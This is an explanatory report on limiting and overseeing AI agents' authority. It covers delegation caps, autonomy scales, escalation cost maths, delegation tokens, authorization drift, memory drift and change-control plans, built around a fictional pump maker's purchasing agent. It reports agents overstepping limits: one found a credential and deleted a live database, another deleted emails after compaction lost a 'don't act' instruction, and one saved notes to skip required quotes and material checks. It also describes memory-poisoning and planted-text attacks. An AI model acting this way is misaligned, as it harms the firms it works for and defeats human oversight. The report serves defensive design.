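| Counterparty | Approved suppliers | The instruments in one room |
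| Duration | Until 31 December | Six weeks |
| Further delegation | May ask another agent for quotes but not let it order | May ask another agent to analyse data but not to run the furnace |

The limits depend on one another. A cap of €10,000 per order doesn't prevent eleven orders of €9,000, so the table also has a monthly cap. A list of approved suppliers prevents payments to fraudsters, but not to a supplier the firm has already overpaid. An approval can also stop making sense before its end date.

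South and colleagues distinguish limits on resources from limits on tasks. Resources, such as folders, accounts and websites, can be listed, and ordinary software can check every request against the list. A task such as "draft a financial report" is much harder to define in advance. People can describe tasks to a language model in plain words, but a phrase like "sensitive data" changes meaning with context, and an attacker may be able to manipulate the model. South and colleagues conclude that plain-language instructions are too unreliable to be the only limit on an agent.

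South and colleagues suggest combining plain-language instructions with formal rules. For example, a user writes that the agent may work in the folders for one project but must stay out of the financial ones. A model turns this into formal rules that name each folder, the user corrects and approves them, and ordinary software then enforces them. South and colleagues leave open how reliably a model can translate the instructions. If it misses a financial folder, a user who only skims the rules will approve the mistake.

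### Scales of autonomy

A single number would be easier to put in a policy than seven limits, and people have proposed such numbers for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the idea to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operating undersea equipment. Two recent scales for AI agents have five levels each. One is in *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a discussion paper, not a policy statement, from the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which brings together four UK regulators. The other is in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* by Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025).

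| Level | DRCF: what the agent is | Feng and colleagues: what the user is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tool: does what the user asks in the moment | Operator: directs the work and calls on the agent for help |
| 2 | Assistant: plans a few steps and leaves execution to the user | Collaborator: shares the planning and the work |
| 3 | Operator: completes a bounded job, such as an expense claim, once authorised | Consultant: gives advice and preferences while the agent leads |
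| 4 | Collaborator: starts and coordinates work, with human approval for high-impact decisions | Approver: steps in only for obstacles and consequential actions |
| 5 | Autonomous actor: makes decisions and manages resources with little human help | Observer: can watch, or switch everything off |

The same name can refer to different levels on different scales. An "operator" is at level 3 on the regulators' scale, where levels are named after the agent's role, but at level 1 on Feng and colleagues' scale, where they are named after the user's. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), which compares many such schemes, includes one in which "consultant" means the AI. A contract that calls an agent an operator should therefore specify which scale it uses. In March 2026 the DRCF placed most deployments at the assistant or operator level and described its top two levels as still mostly theoretical.

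Feng and colleagues define autonomy, which these levels measure, as how far a developer has designed an agent to work without its user. Autonomy is therefore a design choice rather than a by-product of capability. A developer can require a very capable agent to consult someone before every step, or safely let a weak one run alone on simple work. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent may operate.

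The proposed test fits this definition less well. An evaluator first runs the agent without help, then gradually adds human involvement until the agent passes a set of tasks. The result would show how much help the agent needs, which is close to measuring its capability, but how much freedom the agent should have is a separate decision.

A single scale also misses differences within one agent. The pump maker's agent places small orders unobserved, needs approval above €10,000 and must leave changes of material to the engineers, so its level depends on the action. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) partly addresses this by building its levels from four separate kinds of authority, but it still produces a single level out of five.

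The number also doesn't measure how much harm an agent could do unsupervised. Feng and colleagues themselves mention an agent that does calculations all day without supervision, which is highly autonomous but can hardly hurt anyone. At PocketOS, the important fact was that a token for web domains could also delete a database, and neither scale can record that.

### When a decision should go to a person

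The DRCF wants organisations to set clear thresholds for when an agent must seek approval. A short calculation gives a first estimate. Suppose that the agent makes a mistake with probability p, that a mistake costs L, that a reviewer catches a share d of the mistakes, and that each review costs c. Without review, the expected loss is pL. With review, the firm pays c and still expects to lose p(1 − d)L through the mistakes that the reviewer misses. Review therefore pays when

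c + p(1 − d)L < pL

which simplifies to

p × d × L > c

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves an equivalent rule for software that reads invoices and bank statements. If the agent is wrong 2% of the time, the reviewer catches 60% of its mistakes and a review costs £20, then review pays when

L > £20 ÷ (0.02 × 0.6) ≈ £1,667

If the reviewer caught every mistake, the threshold would be £1,000. L is the cost of a mistake, not the purchase price, so a £12 rubber seal can be well above the threshold if its failure could burn someone.

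The £20 figure may be too low even if it covers the reviewer's wages. *Queue & AI* (2026) adds the cost of the delay that each review causes to other work. If that delay costs £10, the threshold rises to £2,500. The catch rate can also fall, because in the model used by *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers become less reliable as escalations pile up.

The formula also assumes that reviewers never change a correct decision to a wrong one. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) shows that handing decisions to a person raises accuracy only if the person is more accurate than the system on those cases. If the agent is right 98% of the time and a reviewer who decides from scratch is right 95% of the time, sending every case to the reviewer lowers accuracy, though it can still make sense to send the hard ones.

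**Uncertain probabilities.** The error rate is usually the least certain number. If the true rate is 0.5% instead of 2%, the threshold in the example is £6,667, and if it is 5%, the threshold is £667. The pump maker would need 149 orders in a row without a mistake to be 95% confident that the error rate was below 2%, by the formula in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*. It would need about 2,995 to show a rate below 0.1%. These counts apply only if the orders are independent, and a hundred nearly identical orders from Keller are not. If the agent saves new notes along the way, the early orders are also weaker evidence of its current error rate.

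Asking an agent how sure it is does not settle when it should act alone, because models differ in the accuracy at which they escalate. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested eight language models on decisions, such as loan approvals, for which there were records of what people chose. Each model received a case with a hint about how predictable such cases are, made a prediction, and then chose whether to act on it or escalate. The paper estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time, which was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. A firm that replaced one with the other could see its escalations change sharply even if its policy stayed the same.

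In a separate comparison, the models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the combinations of model and condition. They did better when they were told that a wrong action counted four times as heavily as an escalation and were allowed to reason at length. GPT-5-mini then made the choice with the lower expected penalty 87% of the time, up from 65%. Further training brought another model, Qwen3.5-9B, to nearly 100%, but only when the prompt stated how accurate a prediction was likely to be. Without that information, it made up figures and fell to about 84%. Newer models may judge their own accuracy better, but the tested models' escalation thresholds did not vary consistently with size or design, so a firm would still have to measure its own agent's threshold.

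**Irreversible losses.** Suppose PocketOS had put the chance of a staging command destroying its live database at one in ten million, and the loss at £500,000. A review that caught 60% of such errors would have been worth three pence. At one in ten thousand, it would have been worth £30, enough to justify spending £20 on it. No small company has the data to tell these two probabilities apart. Expected loss is also a poor guide when a single mistake could close the company, because it may not survive long enough for savings on other decisions to offset the loss.

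For this reason many designs add a flat rule. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has an agent escalate if its chance of success is too low, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds its budget. The guide's examples of irreversible actions include sending emails and making purchases, but a purchasing agent that had to ask before every purchase would save very little work. A flat rule makes more sense for actions that nobody could undo at an acceptable cost.

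Sometimes a company can make the action reversible instead. Before April, a PocketOS employee who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but the same command sent by software took effect at once. Railway has since extended the 48-hour undo period to commands sent by software. This lowers L for every customer without taking any reviewer's time.

### A £15 million property

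O'Reilly Radar's main example is an insurance agent in London that may quote for commercial property worth up to £10 million. It receives an application for a building worth £15 million. The agent has no credentials to issue a quote itself. It can only submit a proposal with the insured value, the premium and the industry, which separate software checks against written limits that the agent cannot edit. Because £15 million is over the limit, the software blocks the quote, even if the agent reports 99% confidence. The software then sends the case to a senior underwriter, who can override the block, change the proposal or drop it.

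The senior underwriter needs authority too. If their own limit is £12 million, the case has to go further up.

The escalation formula can test whether £10 million is a sensible limit. A sample configuration in the article sets premiums at about 2% of the insured value. If a typical mistake misprices the premium by 10%, the loss is 0.2% of the insured value, or £4,000 on a £2 million building. With the figures used above, review would be worth its cost for any building insured for more than about £833,000, so the limit would be far too high. But a senior underwriter's time costs more than £20. If a review costs £240, it is worthwhile once the loss exceeds £20,000, or 0.2% of £10 million. Anyone who sets such a limit is implicitly guessing at error rates and making assumptions about reviewers, even if they never do the calculation.

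The agent might insure a building that is about to burn down, which would be worse than mispricing a policy. The limit caps what the insurer can lose on one such decision.

The software checks a figure that the agent itself supplied, so if the agent misreads £15 million as £1.5 million, the proposal passes. The insured value should therefore come from another source, such as a surveyor's record. O'Reilly Radar describes a design and reports no results from using it. It acknowledges that the checks slow every decision and that someone has to write and maintain the limits, and it calls this overhead excessive for low-risk assistants.

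### Carrying limits to the point of action

Inside one company, the same firm can run the agent and the software that checks it. An order to an outside supplier is harder, because the supplier cannot see the pump maker's rules. South and colleagues propose authenticated delegation, which lets the other side verify who sent the agent and what it may do. It extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, existing standards that people already use when they let a calendar app read their flight bookings. For the purchasing agent it would work as follows:

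1. The buyer logs in with an identity provider and receives a signed token that confirms who they are.
2. The buyer registers the agent with the same provider, and the agent gets an identity token of its own, which can include its known limitations.
3. The buyer signs a third token, the delegation token. It refers to the other two and sets out what the agent may do, when the grant ends and how to check whether the buyer has revoked it.
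4. The agent presents the tokens to the supplier. The supplier's system checks the signatures, the dates and the scope, and accepts the order only if everything fits.

The limit now holds even if the agent has misunderstood it, because a second party can refuse the agent's request. But the system enforces whatever limit it is given, even a careless one. If Crane had signed a delegation token that covered every Railway command, the deletion would have passed all the checks.

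Agents need more specific permission to make payments, since permission to shop is not consent to a particular price. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes several industry schemes. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, the user consents by signing a mandate, which is tied to the contents of the transaction by a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents. If the buyer signs a mandate for 400 seals from Keller at €3,200 but the order reaches the payment stage at €3,900, the codes do not match and the payment should fail. The protocol also returns a receipt. OpenAI and Stripe have a standard for how agents check out, and Visa has one that lets merchants recognise an agent.

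A valid mandate can still cause trouble if someone uses it twice, or if several copies of an agent spend from one budget. Suppose the pump maker has €5,000 left for the month and two copies of its agent each try to spend €4,000 at the same moment. Both find enough money in the balance, and the firm overspends by €3,000. *Provable Authority* proposes a protocol that prevents this by reserving the money before issuing a single-use credential. The first copy reserves €4,000, which leaves only €1,000, so the second has to stop. The protocol also checks people and agents against a single company record of who may approve what.

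None of this would have stopped the faulty seal order in July, because the supplier was real, the amount was within the limit and the buyer had asked for seals. A mandate could have helped only if it had specified which rubber to use.

### Passing authority on

An agent often hands part of its work to another agent, which may hand it on again. Authority should only shrink along such a delegation chain. If A₀ is what the buyer may do, A₁ what the buyer's agent may do and A₂ what the next agent may do, then

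A₀ ⊇ A₁ ⊇ A₂

so each contains the one after it. Otherwise any limit would be easy to escape. An agent with a €10,000 cap could create a helper with a €100,000 cap and ask it to place the order. The rule has to cover totals as well. Ten helpers with €10,000 each satisfy it one by one and can spend €100,000 between them, so their budgets must add up to no more than the budget of the agent that created them. A helper's grant should also end when its parent's does.

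The shared agents that Elsayed and Jones describe break this rule because they run with their creator's access. To follow it, they would have to stay within both their own limits and those of whoever is asking.

*Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) makes bounded delegation a design principle for agents. It explains why delegating to software needs more care than delegating to colleagues, even though companies let people delegate quite loosely and mostly survive. A colleague who signs something off can face questions and sanctions, and people work at a pace that meetings and audits can follow. They also tend to say when they are unsure, whereas a language model writes with much the same fluency whether or not it has good grounds. An outsider can steer an agent by planting text where the agent will read it, which is much easier than manipulating an employee. Granting the agent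 only narrow authority limits what such an outsider can gain.

Sometimes a helper needs authority that its parent lacks. For example, the laboratory agent may need a furnace run at a temperature that it has no right to order. The agent can then pass the request to the furnace manager, who can authorise that run directly.

### Whether any agent should be fully autonomous

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue against building agents that can write and run new code beyond any constraints people set in advance, which is how they define full autonomy. This is the top level of their scale, which ranks systems by how much the model, rather than a person, controls the program. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At successively higher levels, the model chooses between paths, picks tools,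 and decides which steps to take and when to stop.

They examined how more autonomy would affect 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety. More autonomous agents could be more helpful and efficient, and could find solutions that people had not foreseen. But the risks to safety, security and privacy grow as users give up control. Below full autonomy, developers decide which code an agent can reach, so they can block dangerous actions. An agent that writes its own code could act in ways that nobody anticipated. They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when US computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people discovered the error by checking other warning systems. They find no clear benefit in the last step to full autonomy.

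The nuclear example strongly supports human checks on decisions that could kill millions of people, but much less so on orders of seals. The paper is a structured argument and does not measure how much harm agents do at each level. Its definition of full autonomy is also open to interpretation. Coding agents now write and run code all day, and whether one counts as fully autonomous depends on whether anything outside it sets a limit it cannot remove.

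Critics of tight limits reply that such limits defeat the purpose of having an agent. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju point out that an agent that always escalates never reduces anyone's workload. In the earlier example, reviewing a decision where a mistake would cost £200 saves £2.40 on average but costs £20, so a thousand such reviews lose £17,600. O'Reilly Radar adds that people who face hundreds of approval requests an hour stop reading them. Feng and colleagues think the risks of full autonomy may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but that it could be appropriate inside a closed simulation, or where the material is so complex that a user's involvement would add errors.

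This reply is a good argument against constant approvals but a much weaker one against Mitchell and colleagues, who accept semi-autonomous agents and mainly want people to keep the ability to say no. An agent can make a thousand purchases without asking anyone and still be unable to raise its own spending limit. Similarly, the laboratory agent could choose every composition for six weeks while a separate switch keeps the furnace below a fixed temperature. The limit would hinder its work very little unless the best material needs more heat, in which case the agent can ask for permission to exceed it.

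It is hard to set limits that an agent cannot get around. PocketOS had not meant to give its agent a way to delete the live database, but the agent found a credential in a file that allowed it to. To know what its agent can do, a company has to check every credential the agent could find, as well as the access it granted.

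## When the agent or the facts change after approval

On Monday the head of purchasing approves a €14,000 order of pump housings from Keller, with payment in advance. On Wednesday the finance department hears that Keller may be insolvent and puts a credit hold on Keller, which bars advance payments. On Thursday Keller confirms a delivery date, and the agent places the order and pays without checking the finance system. The head of purchasing made a sensible decision and the agent carried it out, but the firm may get neither the housings nor its money back.

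The July seal order failed because the agent had changed. The pump still needed the same rubber as in January. A firm can deal with outdated facts by rechecking an approval just before the agent acts on it, but this helps much less if the agent no longer behaves like the one the firm tested.

### When the facts change

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, calls the first problem workflow authorization drift. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) recounts OWASP's example, in which another purchasing agent gets a token authorizing a purchase, the user's spending limit then falls, and the agent completes the purchase with the old token. OWASP recommends authorizing each action separately and granting permissions that expire soon.

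Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Control for AI Agents*, propose a more elaborate remedy, a state-bound allowance. They separate an approval, which is a recorded decision by a person or an authorized agent, from an allowance, which is the system's permission to go ahead now. In their main example, an insurance agent may approve claims below $5,000 without senior review. It approves one for $4,800, and before the payment goes out a revised estimate raises the loss to $7,200. The system would handle this as follows:

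1. When the agent approves the claim, a controller (ordinary software outside the model) stores everything the decision relied on. This includes the amount, the version of the $5,000 rule and the authority of whoever approved it.
2. Every later event goes into a log that accepts additions but no edits. If an event changes one of the stored inputs, the controller cancels the allowance. The new estimate does this, but a new phone number for the customer would not.
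3. The controller applies the current rules to the current facts. A $7,200 claim needs senior review, so it holds the payment and escalates.
4. Just before any payment, the software that holds the payment credentials asks the controller whether the allowance is still current. No new event may enter the log between this check and the payment.

A cancelled allowance stays cancelled. If the estimate went back to $4,800, the claim would still need a new decision.

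A simpler system would ignore Monday's approval and apply all the current rules on Thursday. Bhadane and colleagues accept that this would catch many of the same changes, including the $7,200 estimate. But the simpler system would miss a change that breaks no rule but removes the reason for the approval. Suppose the head of purchasing chose Keller because Brandt had quoted €15,500, and Brandt cut its price to €12,000 on Wednesday. The firm may still buy from Keller, but the person who approved the order would want to know about the new price.

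To illustrate the design, Bhadane and colleagues wrote 42 cases, each a scripted series of events, and replayed them without a live agent. In 15 cases, an approval later became invalid. A comparison system that checked each proposal only once detected none of these changes. The state-bound system held 14 of the actions in time and compensated for one that was already under way when the facts changed. Given the final facts, 23 actions across all the cases should not have gone ahead. Of these, 15 took effect under the comparison system and one under the state-bound system.

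The comparison system could not have done better, because its designers built it never to check again after approval, and the same people wrote the rules and the test cases. Bhadane and colleagues acknowledge this. The state-bound system's drawbacks are more informative. It sent 14 of 43 proposed actions to a person, up from 5, and reviewers may become less reliable as their queue grows. It also held one harmless payment because the amount had changed, although the new amount was within the same limit.

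The allowance should depend only on the facts that bear on the decision, but it should include all of them. In a separate test, irrelevant events followed each of five approvals. A version that treated every change as relevant reconsidered its decisions 74 times and cancelled all five allowances unnecessarily. The selective version, which responded only to changes in listed facts, reconsidered and cancelled nothing. But it works only if someone has listed the right facts. If nobody at the pump maker thought to list a supplier's credit status, Thursday's payment will go out even if that status has changed.

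The guarantee is also limited to the information and payments that reach the controller. If finance enters the hold on Wednesday but the message doesn't reach the log until Friday, a payment made in between still goes out, even though the system has worked as specified. An employee who pays Keller through the bank's website bypasses the controller. The controller also can't detect a mistyped amount or prevent a fact from changing after the payment has left.

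### How an agent's memory drifts

*Runtime Control for AI Agents* also describes an agent that reads about three separate problems with a property and reports "one material issue" to a junior underwriter, who approves the policy based on that summary. The proposed system keeps the agent's summaries separate from the facts they describe, so that nobody can mistake one for the other. Most agents' memories lack this separation. They consist largely of summaries, and later summaries replace earlier ones.

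Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, distinguish three kinds of drift.

- Semantic drift changes what the agent takes to be true. A user says they like mildly spicy food. The agent's memory shortens this to "likes spicy food" and later to "loves very spicy food", and eventually the agent recommends ghost pepper wings.
- Procedural drift changes how it works. An agent finds a clumsy way around a small technical problem, saves it, and keeps using it after a better way exists. The note about skipping the second quote is a purchasing version.
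- Goal drift changes what it is in effect trying to do. If most of the purchasing agent's notes concern late deliveries, it may come to put speed ahead of everything else, even though its instructions still ask for reliable parts at a fair price.

Summarising is a major cause of semantic drift. A model can read only so much text at once, so the harness periodically replaces older material with a summary, which engineers call compaction. After repeated compaction, the agent is working from summaries of summaries.

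Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured how much learning is lost when one agent hands over to another through a short note. The experiment used 56 small text-based games with hidden rules. In one condition, a single agent played eight rounds and kept its whole history. In the other, a chain of eight agents played one round each, and each left the next a note of at most 300 characters. All six models learned less in the chain, which got about as far in eight rounds as the single agent did in four. The designers could state each game's rules within 300 characters, so the length limit was not the obstacle.

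The main obstacle was that each note drew on the previous note. When Liu let the writers consult the full record of all earlier rounds, the same 300 characters recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the games where it was greatest. It helped little to tell the writers to record their evidence, revise the old note or keep a list of what they had confirmed. These are games, but the lesson probably carries over to suppliers. The pump maker should keep its raw delivery records and have the agent rewrite its view of Brandt from them, instead of updating last month's view. (That would not have corrected the clerk's mistake, which was in the records.)

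Instructions can disappear in the same way. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes a user who asked an agent to suggest emails to delete and told it, "Don't act until I tell you to." The agent obeyed until compaction replaced the conversation with a summary that left out the instruction and described the task as deleting promotional emails and spam. When the user asked the agent to continue, it deleted ten emails. In one of the paper's test sets, no more than 28.6% of such instructions survived compaction.

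*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) found that compaction eroded organisations' own policies 8.3 times as much as hard safety norms. One likely reason is that training already makes models reluctant to do plainly dangerous things, whereas a rule about two quotes exists only in the text the harness summarises. Compaction can't erode the pump maker's €10,000 limit as long as separate software enforces it.

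### Measuring drift

Lam and colleagues propose a measure of semantic drift:

δ = 1 − sim(E(M), E(K))

M is the agent's current memory and K is what the memory ought to contain. E converts a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and sim measures how closely two lists agree. If M and K match, δ is 0. Since nobody has a perfect K, Lam and colleagues suggest using a permanent log of the agent's raw observations instead.

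This would detect large changes better than small, expensive ones. Most such measures would rate "Use Brandt for seals" and "use Keller for seals" as nearly the same in meaning, although the money would go to different companies. And if the clerk's mistake is in the log, a memory that repeats it would not register as drift.

One proposed framework for controlling drift uses a gate to reject new memories that contradict a set of protected facts, a filter to keep out-of-date memories from reaching the agent, and regular corrections of the memory against the raw log. If each update adds an error of at most ε, T updates can add up to Tε. Correcting the memory every N updates keeps the error near Nε, plus any error the correction leaves behind. An agent that updated its memory daily and corrected it weekly would carry at most about seven days of error after six months, instead of up to 180.

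The argument assumes that errors simply add up and that the corrections work. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) predicts that repeated summarising makes errors grow faster, because a stored mistake also affects what the agent looks up when it writes the next summary. That would make regular correction more valuable but harder. Lam and colleagues ran no experiments and present their claims as hypotheses for others to test.

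The framework would have partly helped the pump maker. If the protected facts had included the rules on quotes and materials, the gate should have rejected the note that skips the second quote and the one that treats seals of the same size as equivalent. The agent's remaining note, about Brandt, would have passed because it contradicts no rule. A strict gate can also reject true information. Lam and colleagues give the example of a user who moves house, whose new address contradicts the stored one.

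A firm can measure behaviour instead of memory. The Agent Stability Index in *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) combines 12 measures, including how consistently an agent answers similar questions, which tools it uses and how often people have to step in. The index compares an agent's behaviour with its first 20 interactions, and a score of 1 means perfect stability. An agent counts as drifting when its score stays below 0.75 for three successive windows of 50 interactions.

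In Rath's projections from 847 simulated workflows, task success falls from 87.3% in stable systems to 50.6% in drifting ones, and human interventions rise from 0.31 to 0.98 per task. Nobody observed these changes in a working company. The figures are also partly circular because the index counts human interventions, so systems that score badly on it will tend to have more of them.

Field measurements of drift are scarce. Perhaps the closest is *ContextEcho* (2026), which collected 57 long coding sessions from 29 volunteers. It found that models do not reliably keep their usual helpful-assistant manner through a long session, and that compaction does not reliably restore it. However, it measured the models' manner more than their decisions, and its comparison of models rests mainly on one session. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) presents a drift detector for agents in commercial use but notes that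 it has not yet followed real users over time. Firms can therefore only guess how fast a purchasing agent drifts over six months of ordinary work unless they measure their own.

When an agent oversteps its authority within a single task, it usually does so again when the task is repeated. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) ran each of its test tasks four times. On tasks where an agent overstepped at least once, it did so in about 83% to 86% of the runs on average. A firm that tests the right task therefore has a good chance of finding such failures.

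### Finding the memory responsible

A falling score does not show which memory caused the problem. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for a narrower kind of drift, in which a misleading or planted memory diverts the agent. In its example, an airline-booking agent retrieves five memories, including a harmless one that looks suspicious and a routine-looking one that contains an attacker's payment address. An inspector who read them would probably suspect the harmless one.

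Their solution is to neutralise one memory, by having a language model rewrite it without the suspect instruction, and then run the task again. They record whether the agent's next action changes, whether a previously successful attack fails, whether a policy violation disappears, and whether a failed task now succeeds. They repeat each comparison three times and take the majority result. This is far too slow to do while a customer waits, so they train a small model to predict the results from what the agent knows before it acts. If the predicted risk is high enough, the system rewrites the memory before the agent acts.

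DriftGuard caught 55% to 73% of harmful memories across three sets of tests on agents running GPT-5.6 Luna, with the threshold set so that one harmless memory in ten raised a false alarm. The best general-purpose model that Pan and colleagues tried, Claude Opus 5 with worked examples, caught 40% to 56%. When DriftGuard ran as a live defence, attacks succeeded 3% to 6% of the time across nine combinations of attack and test, compared with 20% to 77% without protection. DriftGuard added about a second and a half to each task.

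These were deliberate attacks, whereas the pump maker's notes were honest mistakes, but the replay method would still be useful after an accident. The firm could repeat the July order without the third note. If the agent then consulted the engineers, the firm could conclude that the note mattered. But testing one memory at a time fails when two are each enough to cause the harm. If the agent had saved the same shortcut twice in different words, removing either copy would change nothing, so the test would miss both. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not capture interactions between memories.

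### Authority that follows the evidence

If an agent changes, the firm could withdraw the agent's authority until someone has tested it again. Shajari proposes a more gradual approach. A person sets the maximum authority the agent can have, and software lowers or raises the agent's authority within that limit as the evidence supporting it weakens or recovers.

The proposal depends on a distinction between whether evidence is valid and whether it applies. Evidence e counts at time t only if

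Valid(e, t) ∧ Applicable(e, Xₜ)

where Xₜ is the current state of the agent and its surroundings, and ∧ means "and". The pump maker's January test is still a perfectly good test of the January agent. It no longer applies to an agent with three new notes. In the same way, a test of a trading agent in calm markets says little about a crash, even if nobody has touched the agent.

Shajari tested a prototype with a simulated broker. The ceiling was $30,000 an order, and in normal markets the evidence supported live trades of up to $10,000. When the market moved outside the tested conditions, the limit fell to $1,000 and the agent could only propose practice trades. The limit returned to $10,000 when the market returned to normal. Replacing the agent's model also reduced the agent's authority, but changing a dashboard's colour theme did not. Each change in authority created a new version number,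 and the system rejected orders with an old number before they reached the broker.

How much authority was left depended on the policy as well as the evidence. With identical facts, a cautious policy cut the limit to $1,000 and stopped live trading, while a more tolerant one allowed live trades of up to $5,000. Someone has to choose the policy and can be asked to justify that choice.

The tests show that the mechanism works as designed in one prototype, but not that it prevents bad trades. The software reacts only to dependencies that someone has listed. Shajari also did not test reducing an agent's authority because its behavior has changed, which is the case that matters most for a drifting agent.

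### Planning changes in advance

Regulators of medical devices have dealt with this problem for longer. Approval traditionally covers a finished product, and as *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) points out, an agent that goes on learning is never finished. The US Food and Drug Administration, or FDA, lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes to a device and how the manufacturer will assess them. It has three parts:

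1. The description of modifications lists the planned changes. A summary of the guidance on Mondaq says that there should be only a limited number, each specific enough to test.
2. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce each change, including what data it will use and how it will retrain the software.
3. The impact assessment sets out the benefits and risks.

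The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The manufacturer then doesn't need a new submission for each change the plan covers, according to the Federal Register (2024) notice of the final guidance. McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* adds that both the change and the way the manufacturer introduces it must match what the FDA authorized.

The EU AI Act takes a similar approach to the systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that assess whether people are creditworthy. An initial conformity assessment checks that a system meets the Act's requirements. According to *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (Akhtyamov, 2026), a later change is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee it in that assessment and it affects whether the system still meets the requirements. For systems that continue to learn, a change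 does not count if the provider determined it in advance, at the initial assessment, and described it in the technical documentation. For credit scoring, the obligations apply from 2 December 2027. An agent that buys seals is probably not high-risk, so the pump maker would be adopting this approach voluntarily.

Both exceptions suit a manufacturer that retrains its software twice a year. They are harder to apply to an agent that may save a new note at any time, because nobody can list the notes in advance. Akhtyamov proposes specifying the kinds of change an agent may make and the test each must pass. The model stays the same, and only the instructions and procedures around it can change. A gate tests and logs every change before it takes effect.

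Akhtyamov simulated this with a program that screened alerts about companies' owners and either flagged or cleared each one. After a change in the law, the program raised too many false alarms, and a search routine proposed edits to fix them. People reviewed every flagged alert but only 5% of the cleared ones, so false alarms were easy to see but most wrongly cleared alerts were hidden. Without the gate, the system accepted any edit that reduced the visible errors. Of the 550 edits it accepted, 309 made it less accurate. It reduced false alarms by flagging fewer alerts, and in 49 of 90 runs it ended up missing more than 10% of those it should have flagged.

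The gate accepted an edit only if it improved results on past cases by a statistically significant amount and spoiled no more than 0.5% of the cases the program already got right. One rejected edit would have removed 287 false alarms but turned 864 correct decisions into wrong ones. The gate accepted 144 of 7,449 edits, and none of them increased errors on a second set of past cases. Akhtyamov calls that a weak check because the two sets were very alike. The gate was also too strict at times. In the hardest setting it blocked the correct repair in half the runs.

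The simulation did not include a language model, but it plausibly explains what went wrong at the pump maker. Late deliveries and slow engineers were obvious every day, while the harm from skipping a material check didn't show until a seal failed. An agent that learns from complaints will tend to drop checks that prevent problems no one has reported to it.

### A change plan for the purchasing agent

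The pump maker could write a plan of its own with the FDA's three parts. The impact assessment would say what each kind of change could cost, and the description and protocol might look like this:

| | Changes | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Free | Prices, stock levels and delivery dates copied from the firm's records | The agent saves the note with its source |
| Retest | A different preferred supplier, a new ordering procedure, retraining, a new model | The change waits until the agent has repeated 200 past orders in a test system |
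| Barred | Fewer quotes, a change of material without the engineers, any change to the agent's limits or credentials or to this plan | Software refuses the change and alerts the head of purchasing |

Under this plan the agent could not have saved the notes about quotes and materials. The note about Brandt would have triggered a retest, which would have shown dozens of seal orders moving to Keller. Someone would probably have asked why, and might have found the clerk's mistake.

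The plan fails if the agent sorts its own notes, because it could file "for rush jobs, skip the second quote" as a delivery tip. A separate program or a person has to do the sorting. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) sets out the principle that whatever proposes a change should not control the audit of it. According to *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), Google's Gemini CLI applies an automatically extracted memory only after the user approves it, while Anthropic's Claude Code saves memories first and leaves them open to inspection and editing. Requiring approval first is safer for a single dangerous note, but neither arrangement helps much with several notes that look sensible one at a time.

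For those, the firm has to look at what the agent does. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) offers questions for deciding when a government agency's update to an AI system is important enough to require public notice, and a company can use them too. They cover whether the update changes how often the system reaches each outcome, changes which factors matter, affects some groups more than others, or alters the system's basic structure. The pump maker could check what share of orders each supplier gets, whether the agent still takes heat resistance into account, and whether small suppliers are losing out.

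The firm should compare the agent with the version it approved in January, not just with last month's. If every monthly check tolerates a change in 2% of orders, six checks could let through a change in 12% without raising an alarm. The January version will become outdated as prices change and the firm adds suppliers, so a person has to approve a new baseline from time to time. The correct answers to the 200 test orders also need updating when the rules change. In Akhtyamov's simulation, a gate that still used answers from before the change in the law rejected all 8,490 proposed edits, including the correct one.

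Undoing a bad change can take more than deleting it. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* notes that a rollback must also restore whatever the system derived from the change. If the pump maker deletes the note about Brandt, a later note that calls Keller "our main seal supplier" may still have the deleted note's effect.

The laboratory agent needs a longer list, because its equipment changes too. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) includes recalibrated sensors, new tools and changes to the workspace among the events that should prompt a reassessment of a robot's safety. It recommends targeted tests for minor changes and possibly a full evaluation when a change affects the robot's physical authority or core behaviour. For example, a new thermometer in the furnace might need only an afternoon of tests, while permission to run the furnace unattended at night would need much more testing.

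### When the vendor replaces the model

The plan lists a new model as a reason to retest, but the pump maker might not get to choose when the model changes. *Recursive Governance* (2026) observes that a vendor's release is not a change event inside the customer's organisation, so ordinary change control does not catch it. Its remedy is for the customer to suspend the agent at once, discard the old record of normal behaviour, and reinstate the agent only after it passes a new round of tests.

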